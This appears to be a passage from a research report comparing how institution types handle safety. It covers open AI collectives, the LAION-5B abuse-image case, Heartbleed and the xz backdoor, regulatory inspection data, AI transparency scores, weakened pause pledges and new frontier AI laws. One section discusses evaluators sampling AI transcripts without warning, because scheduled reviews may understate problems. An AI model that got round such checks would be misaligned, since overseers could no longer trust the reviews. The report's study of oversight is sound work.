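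But these are faults in training, not harmful behaviour by a finished model. Dial lists three goals for the run: making the best possible model by December, showing that Marin can train large models predictably, and giving others a base for further training. None concerns misuse, although an article about a model's architecture might well leave out safety work. Marin has also had to hurry, despite having no investors. The chips arrived in July, and the plan allowed about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 to spare. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, puts its full-time staff at ten, far too few for the kind of safety team a large company can afford.

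Outsiders could do some of this work, but nobody has to. If 1,000 people could read a piece of code, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of studying the lines that contain a dangerous flaw, there is a 37% chance that nobody studies them. Volunteers are also hard to direct towards dull but important tasks. Scotti writes in *How to structure open science collaborations online* that management problems often outweigh the benefits of research by volunteers on Discord, whose backgrounds and skills vary widely.

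Decentralised projects can automate some checks. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, a 2025 paper on another Bittensor project, warns that malicious participants can disrupt training unless the system gives people a reason to behave. In Covenant-72B, a validator program tests whether each contribution improves the model's predictions and penalises participants who seem to have copied someone else's work. These checks protect the model's quality, but they don't test whether the finished model could help someone commit a crime.

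### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION is a German nonprofit that grew out of an online community of volunteers. Its LAION-5B dataset, published in 2022, paired more than 5.8 billion links to web images with captions. Developers used it to train popular image generators, including Stable Diffusion.

In September 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began investigating after another researcher tipped him off about suspicious keywords in a public dataset, according to Fortune (2023). His team compared digital fingerprints of the dataset's images with databases of known child sexual abuse material, so nobody had to view the images. Thiel published the results that December in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). The team found more than 3,000 suspected cases, and outside experts confirmed about a third of them, according to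 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’*.

LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December and announced this the same day (LAION, 2023). It released a cleaned version on 30 August 2024, more than eight months later. LAION (2024) reported removing 2,236 links, including 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed. It called the total an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. Thiel praised the improvements, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

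LAION responded quickly, and its later account was unusually detailed, with a dated list of each check. It complained, with some justification, that it learned of the findings from a journalist only a day before publication. Security researchers usually warn an organisation first so that it can fix a problem before criminals hear about it.

LAION was less careful before the release. It had filtered the data, but its lead engineer had acknowledged on Discord that there was "no guarantee" that it had removed everything illegal. It seemed to Thiel that enthusiasts with little experience of safety measures had built the dataset. LAION now recommends checking new datasets against child protection organisations' lists of known images, a check that would have caught many of these links before publication.

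Openness made the discovery possible. Thiel couldn't have run the same check on a company's secret training data, so similar material there might never come to light. But the dataset had been public for more than a year and a half by then, and finding the images took a tip, a specialist and access to restricted databases. Ordinary volunteers couldn't lawfully have searched for such images by looking at them. Human Rights Watch (2024), another outside group, later identified photos of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the dataset, included without their families' knowledge.

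### Why nobody can recall a released model

LAION could take down its own copy of the dataset but could only urge other people to delete or clean theirs. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out how hard it is to stop an open dataset from spreading when no central authority hosts it. LAION also had no control over models already trained on the images.

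Releasing a model's weights reduces its developer's control over it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, correct it or block a dangerous user, and its records may show what went wrong. A developer that has released the weights can publish a better version and a warning, but it can't change or delete copies people have already downloaded. Like Apertus's developers, it may also have no direct way to hear about incidents.

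This also makes incident disclosure riskier. If a company discovers that its model is good at designing weapons, it can withdraw the model and then publish the finding. If a collective announced the same thing about a released model, it would be telling criminals which model to look for, but keeping quiet would leave everyone else unprepared. Testing before release is therefore more important for a collective, though it has less money for it.

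### Heartbleed and the xz backdoor

Open-source software has a much longer record than open AI, and two famous security failures show how well public inspection works.

OpenSSL is a free software library that encrypts much of the traffic on the internet. A doctoral student contributed a feature that lets one computer check whether another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. The code didn't check that the stated length matched the message. An attacker could send one word, claim it was thousands of characters long, and receive the word plus whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

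An OpenSSL developer reviewed the code but missed the flaw later called Heartbleed, which entered a public release in March 2012. The public learned of it two years later, in April 2014, after Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, independently found it. By then it affected about half a million trusted websites.

At the time, OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer, although some of the world's richest companies depended on it. Within weeks, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others pledged several million dollars to a new fund for essential open-source projects. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. Users of a collective's software can therefore pay for its safety, but these users did so only after an accident.

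The money did not reach every project that needed it. XZ Utils, a compression program included in most versions of Linux, still depended on one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent in useful improvements. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control. He eventually made Tan a maintainer.

In February and March 2024, Tan released two versions of the program with a hidden backdoor that could have let an attacker take over many Linux computers remotely. Tan had put part of the backdoor only in the packaged download, so anyone who read only the public code would have missed that part. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor after about five weeks, when he noticed that logging in to a computer took half a second longer than usual. Few computers had installed it, other than those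 running test versions of Linux.

Collin took back control, reviewed Tan's changes and released a clean version in May. Open-source foundations warned other projects about strangers who push to become maintainers. Those warnings may help, but volunteer maintainers who are overworked still don't have more time.

Companies with employees and managers have similar failures. In 2020, attackers hid a backdoor in an update from SolarWinds, a US company that kept its code private. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, and about nine months passed before FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, discovered the attack. Public code probably helped Freund trace the xz backdoor quickly, but he was also lucky to notice the delay. We can't tell from three famous cases whether open or closed software is safer on average.

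The comparison with AI is weaker when it comes to fixing flaws. People who ran servers with the Heartbleed flaw were its potential victims, so they had good reason to install the fix, yet nearly 200,000 machines were still vulnerable in January 2017. Someone who downloads an AI model to attack others has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

### Does openness make AI safer?

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) came out of the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, which Mozilla and Columbia University hosted in November 2024. It argues that openness allows independent scrutiny, lets people everywhere develop safeguards and brings more cultures into decisions about what counts as harmful. It also treats safety as a property of the whole system around a model, including the filters on its inputs and outputs. For example, a hospital that runs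 its own copy of a model can choose its own filters and needn't worry that the supplier will change the model without warning.

François and colleagues acknowledge that there are few safety tests for languages other than English or for models that handle images and sound, and that defences for AI agents are limited. Companies' hosted models usually come with some filters, while a developer who builds on an open model often has to find and add them. The group included staff of Meta and Mistral, which release open weights, but also people from universities and nonprofits.

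The main objection is that people with a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Filters protect the hospital because it chooses to use them, but a criminal can leave them out. The Convening's argument is therefore much stronger for accidents than for deliberate misuse.

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, as Moonshot did with cyberattack material. EleutherAI, which began as a collective, has made a real investment in safety by studying this approach with Britain's AI Security Institute. But Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes removing dangerous abilities as an open research question.

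How much this matters depends on what the model can do. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that Marin's 67-billion-parameter Snowball model is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. A criminal would gain little by choosing it. The best open-weight models, which come from companies, are a greater concern. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a British government estimate from July that they were only four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking.

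*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing weights in tiers, with openness depending on how safe a model has proved to be. Thinking Machines Lab, a company that publishes open weights, similarly suggests offering monitored access to a model before publishing its weights. It had four outside organisations test its Inkling model before release.

A collective could adopt this policy only if someone had the power to withhold the model. Open Athena could probably do so for Marin, though it would have to stop publishing checkpoints during training. Every participant in Covenant-72B's training held a full copy of the model, so nobody could have withheld it from them. Pluralis splits a model among its contributors' machines, and no machine needs to hold all of it. A group that trains this way could still decide not to release its model.

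## What happens when one regulator judges several types of institution?

Much of the evidence on weapons programmes, universities and collectives comes from individual cases, which people remember because something went unusually badly or well. Inspection records are less selective because they cover ordinary sites as well as notorious ones. When the same inspectors apply the same rules to companies, universities and government bodies, a difference between them also can't come from one type of institution using a looser definition of a violation.

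Other explanations are still possible. A company may do more dangerous work than a university, or have a bigger building where inspectors can find more faults. Inspectors may also be more lenient with one type of institution than another. US records allow comparisons between types of institution under the same regulator for dangerous pathogens, air and water pollution, and nuclear power. None of these comparisons separates startups from large firms or includes anything like an open-source collective.

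### Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens

*Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes how a man with ties to a white supremacist group ordered plague bacteria by mail in 1995, when no law prohibited anyone from acquiring them. Congress responded with the rules on select agents and tightened them after the anthrax letters of 2001. The CDC and the US Department of Agriculture enforce the rules through the Federal Select Agent Program, which registers and inspects laboratories.

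Bjork and Sosin (2017), in *Characterization of Departures from Regulatory Requirements Identified During Inspections*, analysed 296 inspections that CDC inspectors led in 2014 and 2015. The inspectors recorded 1,153 departures from biosafety rules and 1,114 from security rules, or nearly eight departures per inspection. Each departure had a score for its apparent severity, and an inspection's cumulative risk score is the sum of these scores.

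The table gives the median score for each type of institution. It also shows how common each type was among the 275 entities registered with the CDC between 2013 and 2015, according to HHS OIG's *CDC Generally Met Its Inspection Goals for the Federal Select Agent Program* (2017).

| Type of entity | Share of registered entities | Median risk score per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 16% | 17 |
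| Private nonprofit | 5% | 13 |
| Academic | 31% | 10 |
| Federal government | 15% | 10 |
| Nonfederal government | 33% | 8 |

Bjork and Sosin call the second group "private", but the CDC's categories suggest that these are the nonprofits. If the CDC inspected each type in proportion to its numbers, about 15 of the 296 inspections were of private nonprofits and about 47 were of commercial entities. The nonprofit sample is too small for a reliable median, and the commercial sample is more useful.

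On a scale where higher scores are worse, commercial laboratories scored more than twice as high as state and local government laboratories. They also did worse than universities, although surveys of researchers had suggested that academics take fewer precautions than people in industry.

The Federal Select Agent Program has shrunk since then. It had 230 registered entities at the end of 2024, and the CDC was the lead regulator for 193 of them, down from at least 233 in 2015. The programme carried out 196 inspections in 2024.

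#### What the scores leave out

An internal review, CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, had recommended a pilot scheme to score findings by severity. The Federal Select Agent Program now uses three levels, which may differ from the scale behind the 2014–15 scores. Its *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* lists keeping a pathogen in an unregistered room as a serious departure, failing to audit the stock when a lead scientist leaves as a moderate one, and an inadequate warning sign as a low one.

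Adding up scores makes it hard to tell many small faults from one large one. Suppose a low departure scores 1 and a serious one scores 10. A laboratory with ten poor signs would get the same total as one that kept anthrax in an unregistered room. A large site would also tend to score higher than a small one with equally careful staff, because it has more rooms and records to check.

The medians in the table aren't adjusted for an institution's size or the kind of work it does. Bjork and Sosin found that entities holding select agents had a median biosafety score of 6, compared with 4 for those that were registered but held none. The median score was 13 for inspections of maximum-containment laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, and 5 for other inspections. A state health laboratory that registers so that it can identify suspicious samples might hold no pathogens for most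 of the year, which would partly explain its low score.

The federal median probably excludes the laboratories of the CDC, the agency responsible for the 2014 anthrax exposures. Bjork and Sosin used only inspections led by the CDC, but according to HHS OIG, the Department of Agriculture inspects the CDC's laboratories so that the CDC doesn't regulate itself. Even this arrangement isn't fully independent, because both departments that run the programme also have registered laboratories, as GAO charts show.

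Severity scores also depend on the regulator's judgement, and the regulator had a large part in checking the study. CDC's *Characterization of regulatory departures identified during inspections* lists the planned reviewers as ten people in the clearance process, two from the journal and the head of the partner programme at the Department of Agriculture. The results could still be right, but nobody outside the programme appears to have rescored the findings.

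#### Surprise visits and missing reports

Inspectors found worse problems when they arrived without warning. In unannounced inspections, 21% of biosafety findings were in the upper risk levels, compared with 12% in announced ones. For security, the figures were 18% and 7%. This fits what investigators learned at Dugway, where staff often cut back dangerous work before a scheduled visit.

Surprise may not explain the whole difference. The CDC had no formal policy for choosing which inspections to announce, according to HHS OIG. It always announced visits to new applicants, who had not yet started work and so had fewer chances to break the rules. Some unannounced visits followed a complaint, which makes a serious finding more likely.

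Nearly three-quarters of entities reported no theft, loss or release between 2013 and 2015. These categories are broad enough to include a torn glove or an inventory discrepancy, so three years without a report is surprising for a busy laboratory. CDC officials suspected underreporting and thought that entities with no reports for several years might be riskier than those that reported incidents.

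There are too few disasters to check whether a high inspection score leads to harm. The Federal Select Agent Program says that since it began in 2003, no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory, and nobody in the general public is known to have fallen ill from that work.

### Power plants, hospitals and water utilities

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) made a more careful comparison and found the opposite pattern. It used US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) records to compare public and private facilities that do the same job under the same law.

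The Clean Air Act sample covered 3,102 power plants (346 of them public) and 1,009 hospitals (186 public), with records from 2000 to 2011. The Safe Drinking Water Act sample covered 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 3,797 of these utilities, or 89%.

They controlled for each facility's past violations and for earlier action by regulators. They also controlled for the state, the year, and the income, poverty, unemployment and racial make-up of the surrounding county. The air model also included whether a facility was a major source of pollution, and the water model included the utility's size, age and water source.

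| Type of violation | Difference at public facilities | Relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Air: any noncompliance during the year | 1 percentage point more | 9% |
| Air: high-priority violation | 1 percentage point more | 20% |
| Water: health violations per year | 0.02 more | 14% |
| Water: monitoring violations per year | 0.18 more | 29% |

All four differences are statistically significant. A health violation means the water contained too much of a contaminant or the utility did not treat the water as required. A monitoring violation usually means staff missed a sample or reported a problem late. Konisky and Teodoro consider monitoring violations the better guide to management, because a dirty river can be enough to cause a health violation.

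The percentages for water understate the contrast between similar public and private utilities, because they divide the gap in a typical state by the national average. The model multiplies a public utility's expected number of violations by *e* raised to the coefficient for public ownership, which is 0.48 for health violations and 0.55 for monitoring violations. A public utility therefore has about 1.6 times as many health violations as a similar private one, and about 1.7 times as many monitoring violations.

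But violations are rare, so ownership is still a poor predictor of whether a particular facility will break the rules. The gap in health violations amounts to one extra violation every 50 years. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals were out of compliance in a given year, so the best guess for any plant is that it complied, whoever owned it. The previous year's record is a much better predictor. Being out of compliance the year before raised the probability of being out of compliance by 52 percentage points, enough to reverse that guess, although some of those cases may be old violations that nobody had resolved.

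The result also depends on comparing similar facilities. When Konisky and Teodoro included all the large air polluters in the EPA's records, from many industries, public facilities still did slightly worse than private ones, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. An earlier study of water systems by Wallsten and Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, though Konisky and Teodoro argue that its detailed results are broadly consistent with theirs.

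#### Weaker penalties for public bodies

Among power plants and hospitals that broke the Clean Air Act, public ones were about 20% less likely to be fined than private ones, a gap of 5 percentage points. They were 1% less likely to receive any punitive measure, and public water utilities were 3% less likely to face formal enforcement. Only the difference in fines is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro reply that their data cover nearly every regulated facility, so they aren't generalising from a small sample. But chance can still affect which violators a regulator punishes. The evidence that regulators are more lenient with public facilities is much weaker than the evidence that those facilities commit more violations.

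Konisky and Teodoro attribute both patterns to politics. A private utility can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while a public manager may have to persuade elected officials to raise rates. Breaking the rules also has milder consequences for a public body. A fine takes money from the same taxpayers the regulator is supposed to protect, and the EPA "could hardly threaten to put the U.S. Navy out of business".

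Public bodies may also have powerful political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, resisted environmental laws that stood in the way of its Tellico Dam. It lost repeatedly in court and then won an exemption from Congress.

Older, less reliable evidence points the same way. Davies and Probst (2001), in *Regulating Government*, found that public bodies were more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Water Act and accounted for two-thirds of the major facilities in significant noncompliance. The two-thirds figure means little without knowing what share of all major facilities governments ran. Davies and Probst also called the government's pollution data "woefully inadequate".

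Selling public utilities to companies might not fix the problem. Konisky warned that privatisation can reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*. In their policy brief *Environmental Regulation*, Teodoro and Konisky (2015) suggest subsidies to help public bodies comply, stronger political leadership within those bodies and different incentives for regulators.

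### Nuclear plants sold into competitive markets

Nuclear power provides a test of whether commercial pressure makes operators careless. Starting in the late 1990s, many US states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, but the new owners had to sell power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that they would neglect safety to save money.

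*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with the change at those they kept. For example, if unsafe events fell from ten a year to six at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the others, the method would attribute a fall of two to the industry-wide trend and the other two to the sale. The comparison removes any fixed difference between the two groups, such as older equipment, but not a difference in how quickly they were already improving.

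Hausman concluded that safety improved after the sales. In a summary of the research, Hausman (2014) reported reductions in all four of the study's measures: fires, workers' exposure to radiation, serious enforcement actions, and "initiating events", which are unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare. Output also rose by about 10 percentage points at the sold plants, so the owners don't seem to have improved safety by running their reactors less.

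The explanation is that a reactor costs a lot to build but little to run, so every day of operation in a competitive market was very profitable. An accident that closed the plant for months would cost its owner far more than the repairs. A utility with regulated prices could recover many of its costs from customers, so it had less to lose.

But the improvement may be much smaller than Hausman estimated. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of initiating events after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods. The effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Lei and Tsai's objection concerns one of the four measures, and they didn't find that the sales made reactors more dangerous. These data therefore give little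 support to the fear that competition would damage safety, though it is uncertain whether competition improved it.

This compares companies that face market prices with companies that don't. Most of the sellers were companies too, so it isn't a comparison of public and private bodies. The sales also concentrated reactors among fewer owners. Most companies had owned only one or two, but the three largest later controlled more than a third of the country's nuclear capacity, according to Davis and Wolfram in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*. Any improvement might have come from the owners' experience running more reactors rather than from competition.

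### Why do the results point in opposite directions?

Companies did worst among pathogen laboratories, while public bodies did worse in power, health care and water. The table compares the settings.

| Setting | Who did worse | Did the comparison match the type of work? | Can the regulator stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen laboratories | Companies | No | Yes, for any type |
| Power plants, hospitals and water utilities | Public bodies | Yes | Rarely, if the public depends on the service |
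| Nuclear plants | Plants with regulated prices, if any | Yes | Yes |

Differences in the type of work may account for much of the reversal. The gap between public and private air polluters lost its statistical significance once Konisky and Teodoro mixed different industries, and the pathogen study similarly mixes different kinds of laboratory. If companies tend to run larger sites or do riskier experiments, they would score higher even if they were equally careful.

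Whether a laboratory holds pathogens probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because holders had biosafety scores 1.5 times as high as non-holders, while the commercial median was 2.1 times the median for state and local governments. Several such differences together might explain it.

Leniency towards public bodies could also have affected both results. Konisky and Teodoro think regulators may sympathise with other public servants. If inspectors scored government laboratories generously, companies would look worse by comparison. If environmental regulators overlooked some violations at public utilities, the true gap there would be larger than the measured one. Correcting for leniency would make public bodies look worse in both settings, so the reversal would shrink or disappear.

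Sanctions might explain why public laboratories don't do worse than companies. The EPA can't realistically close a city's only water supply, but the CDC can suspend a public laboratory, as it did at Dugway and Texas A&M, so public laboratories have a reason to obey that public utilities lack. This doesn't explain why public laboratories do better than companies, since a company that loses income during a suspension should be at least as careful. Suspensions are also rare. The programme suspended nobody in 2024, and the CDC said in an internal review that its enforcement options were limited and hard to match to the severity of a finding.

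The cost of compliance is a weaker explanation. If public utilities broke the rules mainly because they couldn't afford equipment, the gap should be widest for health violations, which can require expensive treatment works to prevent. It was at least as wide for monitoring violations, which a utility can often avoid by taking samples on time. Sampling takes staff, so money may still matter. But government laboratories also depend on politicians for their budgets, and they had some of the lowest risk scores.

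Some evidence supports experience or scale as an explanation. By the same method, a water utility that serves ten times as many people has about half as many health violations. Larger utilities may employ more specialists, and the new owners of nuclear plants also ran more reactors than the previous owners. However, newer water systems did no worse than older ones, which is some evidence against the liability of newness. Commercial laboratories might have less practice with select agents than government ones, but the medians don't adjust for that.

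The most likely explanation is that the pathogen study compared institutions doing different work, and that public utilities did worse because regulators have little power over them. A study of laboratories matched by size, pathogens and type of inspection would test whether the difference in work explains the pathogen result. If companies still scored higher, an explanation based on sanctions would be hard to defend.

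### What carries over to AI?

No regulator inspects companies, universities and defence agencies for AI safety under one set of rules. If one did, Konisky and Teodoro's argument about sanctions would apply strongly to defence agencies. A fine would move money from one part of the government to another, and a ministry that disliked a ruling could ask for an exemption, as the Tennessee Valley Authority did. The power to suspend a particular system would be a better tool because it wouldn't require closing the whole agency. A military might still argue that the system was essential, as water is to a city.

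Hausman's explanation depends on accidents being expensive for the operator. Suppose a reactor earns $1 million a day and a fault would close it for 60 days. Its owner would gain by spending up to $6 million on maintenance that lowered the chance of such a fault by ten percentage points. An AI developer has the same incentive only if a dangerous incident interrupts its sales. If customers can keep using the model while the developer investigates, the developer has much less financial reason to invest in safety. Hausman similarly notes that the nuclear result relies on a strong regulator that can shut down unsafe plants.

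The nuclear evidence is also about running existing plants. Reactor owners did not need to rush out a new design every few months, while AI developers compete largely by releasing new models. Commercial pressure could therefore push an AI company both to keep its current model reliable and to release the next one too early.

Hausman warns that an owner who expects a plant to close soon may skip repairs because they have few future profits to protect. A startup running out of money is in much the same position. This reasoning supports the theory that financially weak developers invest less in safety, but it would apply equally to a failing unit within a large firm.

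The effect of unannounced visits may apply most directly to AI. Outside reviews of AI usually happen at an agreed time and cover material the developer has prepared. An evaluator with permanent access, like the METR staff at Anthropic, could choose transcripts at random without warning and compare them with those the company selected. If serious problems were much more common in the random sample, the scheduled reviews would be giving too favourable a picture.

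Inspectors of laboratories and water utilities also have detailed rules to check against. AI developers mostly write their own safety frameworks, so an inspector who only checked whether they kept their promises would favor those that promised little. A fair comparison between types of AI developer would first need common rules.

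## What predicts safety practice better than institution type?

A company and a university differ in so many ways that comparing them rarely shows which difference matters. Comparing an organisation with its own past removes many of these differences. If its practices change while its type stays the same, something other than type must explain the change. But several other things have usually changed too, which makes it hard to tell which of them is responsible.

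### Transparency scores from 2023 to 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored six companies in all three of its editions. The table compares the first edition with the third, using figures from Wan and colleagues.

| Company | Type | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Startup | 25 | 66 | +41 |
| Amazon | Large firm | 12 | 39 | +27 |
| Anthropic | Startup | 36 | 46 | +10 |
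| Google | Large firm | 40 | 41 | +1 |
| OpenAI | Startup | 48 | 35 | −13 |
| Meta | Large firm | 54 | 31 | −23 |

Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores of the six companies in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025. The rank correlation between the two years is −0.66, where −1 would be a complete reversal. Large firms and startups each had one large rise, one smaller rise and one fall. On average, a company's score changed by 19 points in two years, about twice the gap between large firms and startups in the 2025 index.

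Scores also diverged within a single year among companies of the same type. Between 2024 and 2025, IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 while Meta's fell from 60 to 31, though both are large firms. Among startups, Writer's score rose from 56 to 72 while Mistral's fell from 55 to 18.

Some of this movement comes from changes in the index. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged in 2025 and made several others stricter, so a lower score doesn't always mean a company disclosed less. The way evidence was collected also changed. Researchers gathered all of it in 2023, but from 2024 companies could submit reports. About half of AI21 Labs' points in 2024 came from previously unpublished information, so its rise partly reflects its willingness to answer questions.

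The new method does not explain the gap between IBM and Meta well, since both submitted reports in both years and faced the same criteria. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). OpenAI also disclosed less, naming Microsoft as its computing provider in 2024 but no provider in 2025. Mistral's fall has more specific causes. Its flagship changed from an open-weight model to a closed one, and it stopped submitting its own report.

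Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. That is probably true, but it doesn't help a forecaster who can only infer a company's priorities from its transparency score. A useful predictor must be something outsiders can observe beforehand, such as a company's customers or the laws that apply to it.

### Why four companies weakened their pause pledges

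Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their pledges to pause development by mid-2026, although none of them had changed type.

Anthropic's 2023 policy implied that the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Anthropic (2026) said it had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such trials finish.

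Anthropic also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said that some safeguards were beyond any single company. For example, the research organisation RAND calls its own security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

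The practical change may be smaller than it looks. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy had an escape clause. The first version covered only an "extreme emergency", but the second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. The 2026 version kept all existing safeguards and added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely. If they were right, the 2023 pledge was never a good predictor of Anthropic's behaviour.

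OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

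Google DeepMind researchers wrote that their security recommendations work only if the whole industry adopts them, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Meta promised in its 2025 framework to "stop development" of a model whose critical risks it couldn't reduce. In April 2026 it replaced that framework with one it called "more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under the new framework, Meta's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk decides whether a model needs more tests or safeguards.

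The judgement that all four retreated comes from the Future of Life Institute and its reviewers, and Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk. Others view some of the new documents more favorably. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI staff member, praises the April 2026 version for tracking some risks earlier and requiring better security against insiders, but criticizes it for not explaining who can block a release.

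Pledges that depend on rivals' behaviour are much weaker than they sound. If two companies each promise to pause unless the other continues, both can continue indefinitely, each citing the other, without breaking a promise.

### Did changes in legal form change practice?

The times when OpenAI became more secretive don't match its changes in legal form. It withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019, a month before announcing its for-profit business, and released it that November. It never released the weights of GPT-3 (2020), and its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, citing both competition and safety. The last two decisions came after the for-profit business began, but OpenAI's models were also becoming far more powerful and valuable, which would give any developer more reason for secrecy.

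OpenAI's Transparency Index score fell from 49 in 2024 to 35 in 2025. Companies had finished responding to their 2025 scores by September, a month before the restructuring that created OpenAI's public benefit corporation. The new legal form therefore can't have caused the fall, though OpenAI was already planning the change. After the restructuring, OpenAI's AI Safety Index grade fell from C+ in the winter 2025 edition to C in the summer 2026 edition, but the company later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its alignment test results.

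Anthropic's trust did not prevent it from dropping its pause pledge. Under the new policy, the trust must now also join the board in approving any decision to go ahead with a model that Anthropic justifies largely by comparison with rivals' models. Anthropic dropped the pledge eight months before it filed to sell shares, so the duties of a listed company weren't the cause, although preparing for a sale might have influenced the decision. In the week it dropped the pledge, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to remove its limits on military use, at great commercial cost. So a company can keep one commitment while abandoning another. Anthropic has been listed only since November, which is too recent to compare its practices before and after.

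xAI changed owners when it merged with SpaceX early in 2026. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the AI Safety Index, it fell from fourth place to seventh and from a D to an F. It also stopped answering the institute's survey. The theories predicted the opposite, because SpaceX had other income.

But the merger may have had little to do with xAI's fall. The Future of Life Institute added indicators on major incidents and military use to the summer edition, and its reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to create sexual images of minors. That scandal began before the merger. xAI was still using its August 2025 safety framework when the institute stopped collecting evidence, so the new owner had not changed the company's written rules.

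### What the new laws require

Three US states and the European Union now regulate frontier developers. The table draws on the Future of Life Institute's summary of the laws, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | In force | Main duties | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the framework duty applies above $500 million in annual revenue |
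| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; pay for yearly independent audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks; secure the model; release it only if the risks are acceptable; report serious incidents | Models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |

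Signing the EU's code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way it complies with the Act. Of the 13 companies in the 2025 Transparency Index, seven signed the whole code and xAI signed part of it.

#### Do the laws treat types differently?

None of these laws distinguishes between startups and large firms by name, but California's revenue test affects them differently because it counts the income of a developer's affiliates. A new laboratory owned by a large firm must therefore publish a framework as soon as it trains a big enough model, while an independent startup with an identical model can wait until its own revenue passes $500 million. Until then, the startup must still report critical incidents and publish basic information about the model.

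Anthropic (2026) has proposed a rule for future legislation that would partly close this gap. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn $500 million a year from AI or spend $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A startup with no product would face the same rules as Google if it met the training and spending thresholds.

Universities and collectives fall outside frontier AI laws mainly because their models are too small. Many large universities have revenue far above California's $500 million threshold, but Marin's biggest model would have needed about 40 times as much computing power to reach the state's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also exempted accredited universities doing academic research, and the EU exempts models developed solely for scientific research.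 A collective that trained a model above California's computing threshold would probably still have too little revenue for the state to require a safety framework.

Defence agencies are mostly outside these laws. American states generally can't regulate the federal government's own operations. The EU Act exempts any organisation's systems, including a company's, if they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption doesn't cover a defence ministry's civilian chatbot.

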